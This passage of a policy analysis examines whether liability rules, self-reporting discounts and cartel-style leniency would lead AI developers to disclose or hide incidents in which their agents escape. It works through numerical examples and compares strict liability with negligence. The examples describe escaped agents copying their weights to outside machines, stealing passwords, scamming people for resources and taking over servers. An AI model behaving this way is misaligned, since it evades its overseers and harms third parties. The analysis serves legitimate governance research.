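The result is most sensitive to the detection probability. If that probability is 0.1 rather than 0.3, a developer under full liability gains by hiding any incident above about $235 million, and even a 60 percent discount doesn't make reporting worthwhile above $800 million. If the probability is above two thirds, the developer always reports, even without a discount.

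Developers know more about the chance of discovery than anyone who sets a discount for reporting. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason people stay silent in practice, since some know from their own circumstances that discovery is unlikely. A discount that suits the average case would draw reports from developers whose agents left thousands of traces, but not from a developer whose agent filled in a single web form.

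The two authors also suggest a partial answer for cases in which the harm is public and only the culprit is unknown. The reduction should be large if a firm confesses while the authorities have little evidence, and small once they have a lot. By that standard, OpenAI would have earned a small reduction for going to Hugging Face, which already had a clue pointing to OpenAI, and Anthropic would have earned a large one for telling the Philadelphia police, who had no idea that an AI system was involved. An authority would have to judge how much evidence existed on the day of the report, which is harder than applying a fixed percentage but not unusual work for a prosecutor.

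The size of the harm also affects detection, in two opposite ways. A billion-dollar loss attracts more investigators than a lost web page, so larger harms should be easier to trace. But the developer also has more reason to obstruct the investigators. Cutting the detection probability from 0.3 to 0.2 is worth $6 million to a developer that owes $40 million and $150 million to one that owes $1 billion. In earlier work that Heyes summarizes, firms invest in making their plants hard to inspect, and heavier penalties can then make pollution worse. AI companies could similarly keep fewer logs, or keep them where only lawyers can read them. It is unclear whether the added investigation or the added obstruction has the stronger effect.

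Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the prospect of liability discourages leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and that changes to the liability rules alone cannot adequately solve this. The second claim seems a little too strong for disclosure, since a discount for self-reporting is a change to the liability rules and can persuade a firm to disclose. But a small discount is enough only if hiding an incident is risky, and liability law does little to make it risky when victims don't know whom to sue. Ramakrishnan proposes that government bodies or neutral experts check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks, which would probably also raise the probability of detection.

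The rule leaves out costs that a report brings regardless of damages, such as hostile headlines or a government inquiry. To include them, c must be the fixed cost of hiding minus the fixed cost of reporting, which can be negative. A negative c may explain why OpenAI was slow to give notice of the Medicare breach, for which it apparently owed very little in damages. If damages are close to zero, a discount on them gives the developer little reason to report quickly.

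Real firms also seem more honest than the rule predicts. Cohen reports that the median administrative fine from the US Environmental Protection Agency was between $5,000 and $10,000 in 1995, yet studies usually find high compliance with American environmental law, such as 75 percent among pulp and paper mills in the early 1980s. Some small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated their chance of being inspected, and some managers may obey the law because they think it is right. The compliance figures are uncertain, however. Cohen reports that a 1979 government audit of air polluters officially listed as compliant found that only 200 out of 921 were, while Heyes puts the share at 3 percent in an audit that year. Large AI companies also have lawyers who can estimate the odds of being caught better than a small workshop can.

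### Harm that grows during the silence

So far the damages have been the same whether or not the developer reports. But an escaped agent may keep doing harm, and victims can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard about. If silence triples the damages, the multiplier applies to the tripled sum, and each dollar of the original damages adds 0.3 × 1.5 × 3 = $1.35 to the expected cost of hiding. Reporting then costs less than hiding however large the original damages are, even under full liability. With these numbers, that holds if silence increases the damages by a factor of more than about 2.2.

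Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that reporting a toxic spill early can help limit its effects. Several later economists build on this point to argue for lower penalties. In Heyes's example, a coast guard sets a very high fine for oil spills, so tanker captains keep quiet, hoping nobody will trace the oil to them, and the cleanup starts late. In a 1996 paper that Cohen describes, Heyes adds that the reduction should depend on how long the pollutant lasts. If it disperses within a day, there is nothing left to clean up and no need to lower the penalty to encourage a report.

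By the same reasoning, a developer should get little for reporting a false tip in a web form and a great deal for reporting unauthorized replication, since a copy of a model on somebody else's machine may keep acting until the machine's owner finds it. The comparison with oil fails in one respect, because a polluter that starts cleaning up gives itself away, as Cohen notes, while a developer can stop a training run, cancel passwords and delete files on its own computers without anyone outside noticing. Innes assumes that a silent firm leaves the mess until the authority catches it, which is therefore too pessimistic for damage inside the company. The assumption fits damage outside better, since the developer can't replace Hugging Face's credentials or fix a hole in an Australian government server without telling the owner.

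Growing harm encourages a developer to report only if reporting can still prevent some of it. Suppose an escape has caused $500 million in damages by the day the developer discovers it, and the damages will reach $1.5 billion if the developer stays silent. Hiding has an expected cost of $875 million, so the developer should report at once and pay the $500 million. Now suppose its managers hesitate for a month, or its monitoring catches the escape a month late, and the damages have already reached $1.5 billion and stopped growing. Reporting would then cost $1.5 billion, while hiding would still have an expected cost of $875 million, so the developer would rather keep quiet. A developer with slow monitoring is therefore more likely to discover an escape too late to gain by reporting it.

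### When the developer cannot pay

Kaplow and Shavell assume that a firm's wealth is at least as large as the harm it can do, although they note that their main results don't depend on this. The assumption may well be false for an AI disaster. A firm that owes more than it has is judgment-proof, and any further liability costs its owners nothing.

Take a developer with $50 billion in assets that creditors could actually seize, and an escape that has caused $200 billion in damages. If it reports under full liability, it loses everything, or $50 billion. A 60 percent discount brings the bill down to $80 billion, and it still loses everything. If it hides, it has a 30 percent chance of losing its $50 billion, plus the fixed $200 million:

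0.3 × $50 billion + $0.2 billion = $15.2 billion

(This assumes that bankruptcy does not wipe out the fixed cost, which is roughly right for money already spent and for penalties on individuals.) So the developer hides the incident with or without the discount. It would report only if the law limited its payment to less than about $15.2 billion. A percentage discount would have to be at least 92.4 percent to achieve this, and more than 96 percent if damages were $400 billion. A fixed dollar cap would not need to change with the damages, though it would depend on how rich the developer is.

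A $15 billion cap on liability for a developer that reports an escape would cover less than 8 percent of the $200 billion harm, but it gives up almost nothing if the developer would otherwise have hidden the escape. In that case, victims would have had a 30 percent chance of sharing the firm's $50 billion, or $15 billion on average. The cap gives them about as much with certainty, and sooner. Kaplow and Shavell's formula also gives $15 billion when the largest possible fine is everything the firm owns. The case for the cap is much weaker if a $200 billion disaster would be hard to hide. At a detection probability of 0.8, the developer would report even if it had to pay up to about $40 billion, so a $15 billion cap would leave victims with about $25 billion less than they could have received.

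The discount stops working well before damages exceed the developer's assets. With $50 billion in assets, the developer can pay one and a half times the damages only up to damages of $33.3 billion. Beyond that, the expected cost of hiding stays at $15.2 billion while the discounted bill for reporting keeps rising, and the two are equal when damages reach $38 billion. A 60 percent discount therefore fails to make reporting the cheaper choice for any escape that does more than $38 billion of harm.

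Companies also have some control over how much they can lose. Heyes cites evidence that large American corporations put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets, so that losses from a disaster cannot reach the rest of the group. The model bill's rule on parent companies partly guards against this.

The analysis so far assumes the damage is already done. Early in an escape, the developer may instead try to contain the model secretly. Suppose a model has copied itself to machines outside the company. A public warning would certainly stop it, but cloud providers would have to shut down thousands of customers for a few days, and the developer would owe $15 billion for the disruption. A secret search has an 80 percent chance of finding every copy before any of them does harm. If the search fails, the model causes $200 billion in damages and everyone learns which developer it came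 from.

The expected harm from the secret search is $40 billion, so a developer that had to pay in full would give the warning. A developer with only $50 billion to lose has an expected cost of 0.2 × $50 billion, or $10 billion, which is $5 billion less than the cost of warning, so it gains by searching in secret. Cohen describes the same distortion in safety decisions made before an accident, where a firm that can declare bankruptcy in the worst cases behaves as if it liked risk. The secret search may also be hard to stop, because if it is going badly and the expected bill already exceeds the company's value, the owners lose nothing more by searching for another week, even though the delay adds to everyone else's losses.

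The numbers are invented, and a company's staff might refuse to take such a gamble even if it benefited shareholders. Still, a discount on the final damages doesn't help much here. The developer has to be better off giving the warning on the first day, when the harm is still small and the developer has good reason to think it can fix the problem alone.

### The Uber breach and the people who decide

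Bankruptcy protects a company's owners from further loss, but it does not keep an executive out of prison. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the threat of imprisonment for silence makes confession more attractive, and that if everyone confesses, the state never has to jail anybody. However, their model has one actor who both decides whether to confess and bears the penalty, while in a company those are often different people.

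Uber, the ride-hailing company, hid a data breach for about a year. In November 2016, hackers told the company that they had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which was investigating a 2014 breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Nobody told the FTC. A new chief executive arrived in 2017, disclosed the breach that November and dismissed Sullivan.

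Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the fifty states and the District of Columbia. Federal prosecutors agreed not to charge the company and gave its new management credit for coming forward, but they charged Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

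Hiding the incident was a poor bet for Uber as a whole, since the secret lasted only a year, but its security chief had different incentives. Shareholders would pay any damages, while disclosure would have raised awkward questions about testimony he had just given. A 60 percent discount on Uber's bill would have been worth very little to him. The rule can be applied to him with his own version of each quantity, and the largest were probably his job and his reputation. He, rather than the company, received the criminal penalty, which is an argument for personal penalties if the aim is to influence whoever makes the decision. But this is one case, and a sentence of probation may not deter an executive who expects to lose his career by reporting.

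The case also shows why companies struggle to keep secrets. Uber's silence ended when a chief executive who had played no part in it took over. If each person who knows about an escape has a 5 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, ten people have a 60 percent chance of keeping it secret that year and thirty people have only a 21 percent chance. Engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers may all know about an escape, so the detection probability may be higher than the victims' ignorance suggests. Colleagues do not act independently, though, because they share lawyers, may hold shares that would fall in value, and can see what happened to the last person who spoke up. A reward for whoever confesses first would counter these pressures to stay silent.

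Personal penalties can also discourage employees from finding out about an escape, since they may risk prosecution for hiding it and dismissal for reporting it. Angelucci and Han, who study firms and their employees as separate actors, observe that when a company reports wrongdoing, the reporting scheme often protects the employees involved as well. Schemes for employees who report on their own are rare, and they don't systematically address what happens to the company. An engineer at an AI developer who wanted to report an escape against a manager's wishes would therefore have fewer precedents to rely on than the company would.

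## Does strict liability encourage concealment more than negligence does?

A careful developer has more reason to hide an escape under strict liability than under negligence. Negligence gives a careless developer more reason to hide what caused the escape. Either rule can also discourage developers from looking for escapes. Which rule does so more depends on how often victims can trace harm to the developer and whether courts treat a failure to look as careless. Scholars disagree about the two rules mainly over safety and compensation, but the choice between them also affects how much a developer risks by reporting.

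### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance, objects that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits somebody. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. He expects courts to likewise ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have built the model at all.

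Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe, so a victim suing for negligence may be unable to name a specific precaution the developer should have taken. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence encourages developers only to adopt established precautions, whereas strict liability also rewards them for inventing better ones. Courts would also find strict liability easier to apply because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

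Neither rule works for a disaster so large that the developer can't pay. Weil's solution is to add punitive damages when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. He calls such cases near misses or warning shots. ("Warning shot" is the clearer name, because these events do hurt people.)

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and coerces 100 people into taking a risky drug, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Suppose a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

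0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

The developer would then owe $10 million in compensatory damages and $2 billion in punitive damages. An escape could also qualify. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil describes a system that scams people online to gather resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before somebody shuts it down.

Weil admits that courts are unlikely to adopt this on their own. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a ratio of 200 to 1 is far above what the Supreme Court has accepted in most cases. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, though the constitutional limit on the ratio might remain.

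### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks negligence law can largely deal with escaped AI systems. Unlike product liability, it clearly covers a model that escapes during internal testing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The company could owe damages under existing law for failing to contain the worm.

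Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that courts would ignore the decision to build or release a dangerous model. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In his view, a developer that told a jury its model's behavior was impossible to prevent would risk punitive damages.

He concludes that each rule is worse for disclosure than the other in one respect. Strict liability makes it riskier for a developer to create evidence that its system caused the harm, because that evidence is almost all a victim needs to win. Negligence makes it riskier to create evidence of carelessness.

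Even under strict liability, evidence of carelessness could expose a developer to punitive damages and to larger awards for pain and suffering, which juries tend to increase when they think a defendant behaved badly. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan considers that a serious drawback, because compensatory damages alone can deter too little.

### The open-weights example

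Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer deciding how to release a model. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and give customers access through an interface that can log what they do. Publishing the weights carries a higher risk of misuse. But if criminals use the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was used, which logs might have shown. The developer can therefore reduce the damages it expects to pay by choosing the more dangerous release.

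Suppose an attack would cause $1 billion of damage, and the chance of one is 1 percent if the developer restricts access to its model and 2 percent if it publishes the weights. Suppose also that victims can trace 80 percent of attacks made through the restricted interface, but only 10 percent of those made with downloaded weights. With these invented numbers, publishing the weights doubles the expected harm from $10 million to $20 million, but cuts the developer's expected damages under strict liability from $8 million to $2 million.

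Under negligence, a developer that restricts access and takes other reasonable precautions should owe nothing. If it publishes the weights without a good reason, its expected damages are still $2 million, so the safer release now costs less.

This is a real but small advantage for negligence. A jury considers the developer's carelessness only if the victims can trace the attack, so the expected penalty for carelessness is also just $2 million. A developer that expected to gain $3 million from an open release would go ahead. One with respectable reasons for publishing, such as helping outside researchers, might not be negligent, and then the law would give it no reason to prefer the safer release.

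The same reasoning applies to records of what agents do during tests. Under strict liability, detailed logs help a developer stop an escape early, but in court they mostly help the victims. Under negligence, a careful developer also needs the logs to prove that it was careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Once most developers keep such logs, a developer without them would therefore look careless.

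### Careful and careless developers

Suppose an escape has caused $1 billion in damages. As before, assume that hiding it carries a 30 percent chance of discovery, which raises any damages by half, and $200 million in other costs. Under negligence, assume a careful developer still has a 10 percent chance of losing in court. A careless one is sure to lose if it discloses everything, but victims who never see its internal records have only a 30 percent chance of proving fault.

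| Rule and developer | Disclose everything | Disclose only the escape | Hide the escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, any developer | $1 billion | $1 billion | $650 million |
| Negligence, careful developer | $100 million | More than $100 million | $245 million |
| Negligence, careless developer | $1 billion | $300 million | $335 million |

The careful developer hides the escape under strict liability but reports it under negligence, unless the damages exceed about $3.6 billion. Above that amount, even a 10 percent chance of losing is expensive enough to make it hide. But hiding also looks bad to a jury. If it raised a careful developer's chance of losing to 50 percent once somebody found out, the developer would be better off reporting whatever the size of the damages, provided it could pay them.

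The careless developer does best by admitting the escape but withholding the explanation. For example, it might tell the hospital that its agent wiped the records without mentioning the alerts its staff ignored. This result is less certain than the one for the careful developer, because a small change in the assumptions reverses it. If the victims had a 60 percent chance of proving fault without the developer's cooperation, disclosing only the escape would cost it $600 million, while hiding the escape would cost $470 million. The victims' chance could well be that high, since American courts can order a defendant to hand over internal documents.

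Reports under negligence would therefore come disproportionately from careful developers. A regulator that relied on these reports would learn least about the companies with the worst practices, and might conclude that the industry was safer than it is. Strict liability doesn't skew the reports in this way. A developer that reports under strict liability also has less reason to be evasive about the cause, as long as punitive damages are unlikely.

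The advantage of negligence also depends on courts clearing careful developers, and Ramakrishnan's own reform would make that less likely. He wants courts to let a jury find negligence without further proof when a model clearly malfunctions. One possible test is whether the model did something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network would almost always meet that test.

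Suppose the reform raised the careful developer's chance of losing from 10 to 40 percent. Reporting the escape would then cost $400 million and hiding it $380 million, so the developer would hide it. Ramakrishnan accepts that his reform would bring negligence closer to strict liability, and that negligence would lose some of its advantages.

If Weil is right that negligence seldom covers unpredictable failures, developers can report such failures fairly safely, but only because the victims will go uncompensated. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can find fault in these cases. If they can, more victims will be compensated, but developers will have more to lose by reporting.

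### What fault-based lawsuits bring out

Negligence may have another advantage. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that fault-based lawsuits produce more public information about dangerous corporate behavior. A plaintiff who must prove fault has to investigate a company's precautions, internal debates and trade-offs between risk and profit, which a plaintiff under strict liability can skip. Ramakrishnan cites evidence from the car industry that private lawsuits have helped start safety recalls.

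He doubts that the difference is large for AI, because plaintiffs investigate a company's conduct anyway in the hope of winning punitive damages. In one lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. But the family sued under existing law, where plaintiffs often have to prove fault to recover anything, so the case is weak evidence of how thoroughly plaintiffs would investigate if they could win without proving fault.

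For an escape, this benefit arises only after somebody knows whom to sue. Even a careful developer that expects to win may be discouraged from reporting if opposing lawyers could read years of its internal messages. Fault-based lawsuits could then reveal more about each known escape while reducing the number that become known. Most viable claims also settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and a company can settle early partly to keep its documents out of court.

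### Forensic findings that nobody writes down

Cyber insurance offers some evidence of how companies behave when investigations can be used against them. After a data breach, the company's insurer sends a lawyer, known as a breach coach, who brings in the technical investigators. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They expect companies to do the same with AI.

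Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods describe the practice in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), for which they interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to breaches. They found that lawyers often limit what investigators put in writing and who inside the company may see it. Some tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Privilege doesn't reliably protect a written report. In 2020, for example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its breach.

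All fifty US states require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. So victims usually learn that a breach happened, but not why. This matches the careless developer's best choice in the table and supports Ramakrishnan's point that negligence makes evidence of fault expensive. It doesn't show that strict liability would do better overall, because no comparable group of companies faces strict liability for breaches.

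Trout and colleagues think strict liability for certain catastrophic harms would help, because insurers could then concentrate on technical risks instead of "gaming legal risk". They also want governments to change liability and court disclosure rules so that companies don't gain by hiding or destroying incident data. Weil is one of many contributors to their report, which notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of its claims.

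### Choosing not to look

A developer can avoid deciding what to write down by never investigating. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) describes this problem in the chemical industry. A manufacturer that never researches its chemicals is harder to sue, because someone who falls ill has to prove that a chemical can cause the illness, and the manufacturer is often best placed to do that research.

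Steven Shavell is more hopeful in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, a firm must pay for all the harm it causes, so it has good reason to learn about its risks in order to prevent that harm. Under negligence, the firm's incentive to learn depends on whether courts judge it by what it knew or by what it should have found out.

The two views differ mainly in how often they expect the firm to pay. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to review old test runs. The review has a 10 percent chance of finding an escaped agent that has already done $100 million of harm and will do another $400 million unless somebody stops it. The review would prevent $40 million of harm on average, so the developer should do it.

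Under strict liability, the review costs the developer

$5 million + 0.1 × $100 million = $15 million

if it reports and pays for what it finds. Not looking costs it 0.1 × $500 million, or $50 million, multiplied by the chance that victims trace the harm. If they always do, the developer is far better off looking, as Shavell predicts. If they do so only 10 percent of the time, not looking costs just $5 million and the developer stays ignorant, as in Wagner's account. The two options cost the same at 30 percent.

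Now suppose negligence applies and the developer has otherwise been careful. If courts consider only what it knew, it owes nothing for not searching and saves the $5 million review. If courts treat the failure to search as negligent, the expected cost of not searching is again $50 million multiplied by the chance of tracing. A developer that searches has been careful and pays only for the review, so it will search whenever the chance of tracing is above 10 percent. Negligence therefore encourages searching more than strict liability does if courts expect developers to search, and less if they don't.

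Ordinary negligence law generally considers what a reasonable firm should have known. It is less clear that a reasonable developer would review billions of old runs. But OpenAI and Anthropic both did large reviews of past runs in the summer of 2026, so another developer would find it harder to argue that nobody does this.

Liability can also discourage a company from monitoring for wrongdoing as it happens. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) considers a company that is criminally liable for its employees' crimes. Closer monitoring deters some crimes but also uncovers others that prosecutors can charge to the company. If the added liability outweighs the benefit of preventing crimes, the company will monitor less.

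A developer that monitors its agents faces a similar trade-off, since the alerts that help it stop an escape may later help a victim prove that the developer caused the harm. The two trade-offs are most alike under strict liability. Under negligence, alerts can also be used against a careless developer, but one that responded well to them can use the records in its defense.

### Small escapes below a catastrophic threshold

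The Future of Life Institute's model bill sets a $1 billion threshold for property damage, so a careful developer that reported a small escape early would pay little in damages, and reporting might help it avoid very large damages later. But the report would also create a record linking the developer to the escape if a disaster followed.

Suppose a developer catches an escape that has done almost no damage. If it says nothing, there is a 5 percent chance that the escape grows into a $2 billion disaster, and victims would trace 80 percent of such disasters. The expected bill is

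0.05 × 0.8 × $2 billion = $80 million

Reporting costs the developer $20 million in bad publicity and official inquiries, and it makes certain that any disaster will be traced to the developer. If a warning would cut the chance of disaster to 1 percent, the total expected cost of reporting is $40 million, so the developer should report. If it would cut the chance only to 4 percent, the total is $100 million and the developer would rather keep quiet. At 3 percent, reporting and silence both have an expected cost of $80 million.

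The threshold therefore encourages early reports when outsiders can act on them, such as when an agent has stolen passwords or copied its weights to somebody else's machine. It does less to encourage reports of escapes the developer has already contained, even if other companies could learn from them.

The threshold would also give a developer whose losses are close to it a strong reason not to finish searching for victims. A careful developer whose agent has caused $990 million of property damage might owe nothing. If it then searches its records and finds further victims with $20 million in losses, it could owe the full $1.01 billion. Such searches can reveal more harm, as they did when OpenAI found further affected services in its own records after the Hugging Face break-in.

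Weil's punitive damages would remove the main advantage of the threshold, because even a small escape could lead to very large damages. On the same assumptions as in the table, an escape with the damages from his clinical trial example, $10 million compensatory and $2 billion punitive, would cost a developer about $2 billion to report and about $1.1 billion to hide. With compensatory damages alone, reporting would cost $10 million and hiding more than $200 million, so punitive damages would make the developer prefer to hide an escape it would otherwise readily report.

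Weil doesn't discuss concealment in his 2024 essay. He comes closest on the AXRP podcast, where he endorses an argument by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that punitive damages should make up for victims who never sue, including those who never learn who harmed them. If only one victim in three finds out, for example, damages should triple. This discourages concealment only if courts limit the increase to developers that hid an escape. If courts also triple damages for developers that came forward, reporting becomes more expensive.

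Weil's own plan also depends on warning shots becoming public. He estimates that if 1,000 of them occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. That sum is about $10 billion under current policies, by his estimate, so the limit would be $10 trillion. If developers hid nine warning shots out of ten, it would fall to $1 trillion. Weil could reply that developers would work harder to prevent warning shots if they expected to pay for them, but he also worries that they might eliminate the small, compensable cases without fixing the catastrophic risk. Hiding those cases could cost developers even less than eliminating them.

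His proposal for compulsory liability insurance may help more. An insured developer that reports an escape mostly pays higher premiums instead of the whole bill, and liability policies commonly require prompt notice of an incident. Insurers could also require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, as Trout and colleagues advise. But insurance would not help much with punitive damages, which some American states don't allow insurers to cover.

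Hiding an escape is usually worse than hiding its cause, because nobody can investigate the cause without knowing that the escape happened. That is a reason to prefer negligence when the damages run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. However, negligence makes developers less likely to hide an escape only if they believe they could convince a jury they were careful. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI kept an evaluation running without automated safety review after an alert about its agents, and a company with that in its records could not be confident of winning a negligence case.

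## What does leniency for cartel members show about rewarding confession?

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids. Cartels are hard to discover from outside, so competition authorities have rewarded members for confessing since 1978. A company that confesses may still face large private lawsuits, as an AI developer that reported an escape would. The rewards work best when each member fears that another will confess first. A developer hiding an escape usually has no partner to fear, so the pressure to confess would have to come from employees, contractors or victims.

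### The American and European programs

The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department prosecutes cartels as crimes. Under its original leniency program, prosecutors decided case by case whether to grant a confessing firm immunity, and about one firm a year applied. In August 1993 the Division gave up most of this discretion. The first firm to confess before the Division has heard of the cartel now receives immunity automatically if it meets published conditions, and so do employees who cooperate. A firm can also qualify later, if prosecutors don't yet have enough evidence to convict it.

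Applications then became common. GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a review by the auditing office of the US Congress, counted about 11 a year in the five years before 2003 and 25 in 2003.

Only one firm per cartel can receive immunity. A firm that suspects a violation can ask for a marker, which holds its place in line, often for 30 days, while its lawyers investigate. It must then admit to a crime, help prosecute the other members and try to compensate the victims. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy and Procedures* (2022) also excludes any firm that forced others to join or was clearly the leader.

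That version of the policy, from April 2022, added a requirement to report promptly. Before then, a firm had to stop the illegal activity promptly but could confess later, according to a lawyers' note on JD Supra. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Division, said that a company that "sits on its hands hoping it goes unnoticed" does not deserve leniency. The Division generally counts the time from when the board or a company lawyer first hears of the violation. By that test, the count would not have started when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026, unless the team told the board or a company lawyer.

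The European Commission introduced its own leniency program in 1996 and revised it in 2002 and 2006. The first firm to confess can escape the fine entirely, and later firms can have theirs cut by up to half if their evidence adds significantly to the case. The Commission cannot send anyone to prison. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders*, 52 percent of convicted cartel members received a reduction, and the average reduction was 45 percent.

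### Why being first matters

Two firms have fixed prices, and each has overcharged its customers by $40 million. A convicted firm pays a $100 million fine. American law also lets customers claim three times their loss, known as treble damages, so each firm owes its customers another $120 million. If both firms keep quiet, the authorities have a 20 percent chance of catching them, and the expected cost to each is

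0.2 × ($100 million + $120 million) = $44 million

The first firm to report pays no fine. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows the expected cost to one firm. In the last row, the first to report pays only single damages.

| What the firm does | The other firm stays silent | The other firm reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $44 million | $220 million |
| Reports, and owes treble damages | $120 million | $170 million |
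| Reports, and owes single damages if first | $40 million | $130 million |

With treble damages, a firm should report only if it expects its partner to report, so the outcome depends on how much the two trust each other. With single damages, reporting is cheaper whatever the other firm does, so both report and pay $130 million on average, nearly three times what they would have paid if both had kept quiet.

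Real cartels are somewhat more stable than this because members that stay quiet also keep earning illegal profits. But members can still fear a partner's confession more than discovery by the authorities when the chance of discovery is small.

### Evidence from real and laboratory cartels

Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so researchers must infer whether leniency reduces their number. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) built a model of cartel behavior and applied it to all the charges the Antitrust Division brought over 20 years. If leniency makes cartels easier to catch, discoveries should jump when it starts. If it also discourages firms from forming cartels, discoveries should then fall because fewer are left to find. American discoveries rose after 1993 and then fell back, and Miller's tests are consistent with both effects. The fall is harder to interpret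 than the rise, since discoveries would also drop if the remaining cartels had become better at hiding.

Other researchers study how long cartels lasted before they were discovered. In a theory by Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang, an effective enforcement policy makes the weakest cartels collapse at once. The authorities then discover mostly stable, older ones, so the average duration of discovered cartels rises at first, then falls as cartels in general become less stable.

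In *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, Borrell, García and colleagues (2024) studied 227 cases. Cartels affecting trade between EU countries could apply for leniency from 1996, while purely Spanish ones had to wait until 2008. Comparing the two groups before and after each date, they estimate that the duration of discovered cartels roughly doubled in the short run and fell by about 57 percent in the long run. They say they cannot tell whether leniency stabilizes the cartels that remain hidden. An earlier study of the EU program by Steffen Brenner found no evidence that more cartels were discovered, but its data ended in 2003, soon after the program's first major revision.

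In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe every cartel, including those that would stay hidden in a real market. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had volunteers play competing firms under different rules. Fines without leniency led to fewer cartels but higher prices, apparently because players reported partners who undercut them, which discouraged undercutting. Adding leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining cartels more stable. When players could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. However, an executive who reports a real cartel may be risking a career, which is much more than the modest payment these players risked.

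Several theorists warn that leniency can help cartels. Massimo Motta and Michele Polo pointed out in 2003 that firms have less to fear from joining a cartel if they can count on a reduced fine. They still thought leniency could be worthwhile for an authority with limited resources. *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* concludes that complete leniency always makes collusion harder, while partial leniency, like the American version, can make it easier than it would be with no leniency.

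Harrington and Chang worry that leniency cases take up staff time, and that an authority that concentrates on them may stop looking for cartels whose members trust each other. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, warn that authorities can use leniency to win many convictions at the expense of deterrence. This is a real possibility in the EU, where 75 of the 104 cartel cases that Borrell and colleagues counted under the leniency program began with an application. An AI regulator that only processed developers' reports would make the same mistake by not looking for unreported incidents.

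Firms also don't always confess quickly. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?*, examined 16 years of Commission decisions and found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. A late confession can still help convict the other members, but it can't protect customers who have already overpaid.

### Damages after a confession

Customers can still sue a firm that has immunity from prosecution, and GAO reports that they almost always do once they learn of a cartel. Each member is liable for the whole cartel's treble damages and has no right to make the others contribute. In the two-firm example, either firm could therefore owe all $240 million.

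In 2004 Congress tried to reduce the damages that cartel members pay after confessing. Under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act, a leniency applicant owes only the actual damages from its own conduct, provided it gives the victims timely help with their lawsuit. The act also raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten and the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million.

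The discount costs victims little if the other members can pay. The firm that confesses owes $40 million, and its partner remains liable for the other $200 million. The victims also receive documents and witnesses from inside the cartel. In most of the 17 lawsuits GAO studied, the victims' lawyers said this evidence had strengthened their case.

It is less clear that the act produced more confessions. The Division received 78 applications in the six fiscal years before it and 81 in the six years after. However, successful applications about cartels the Division had not known of rose from 17 to 33. These are the most valuable applications, and the discount on damages may partly explain the rise. But Congress had also increased the penalties, and more foreign governments had started leniency programs, so firms could confess in several countries at once.

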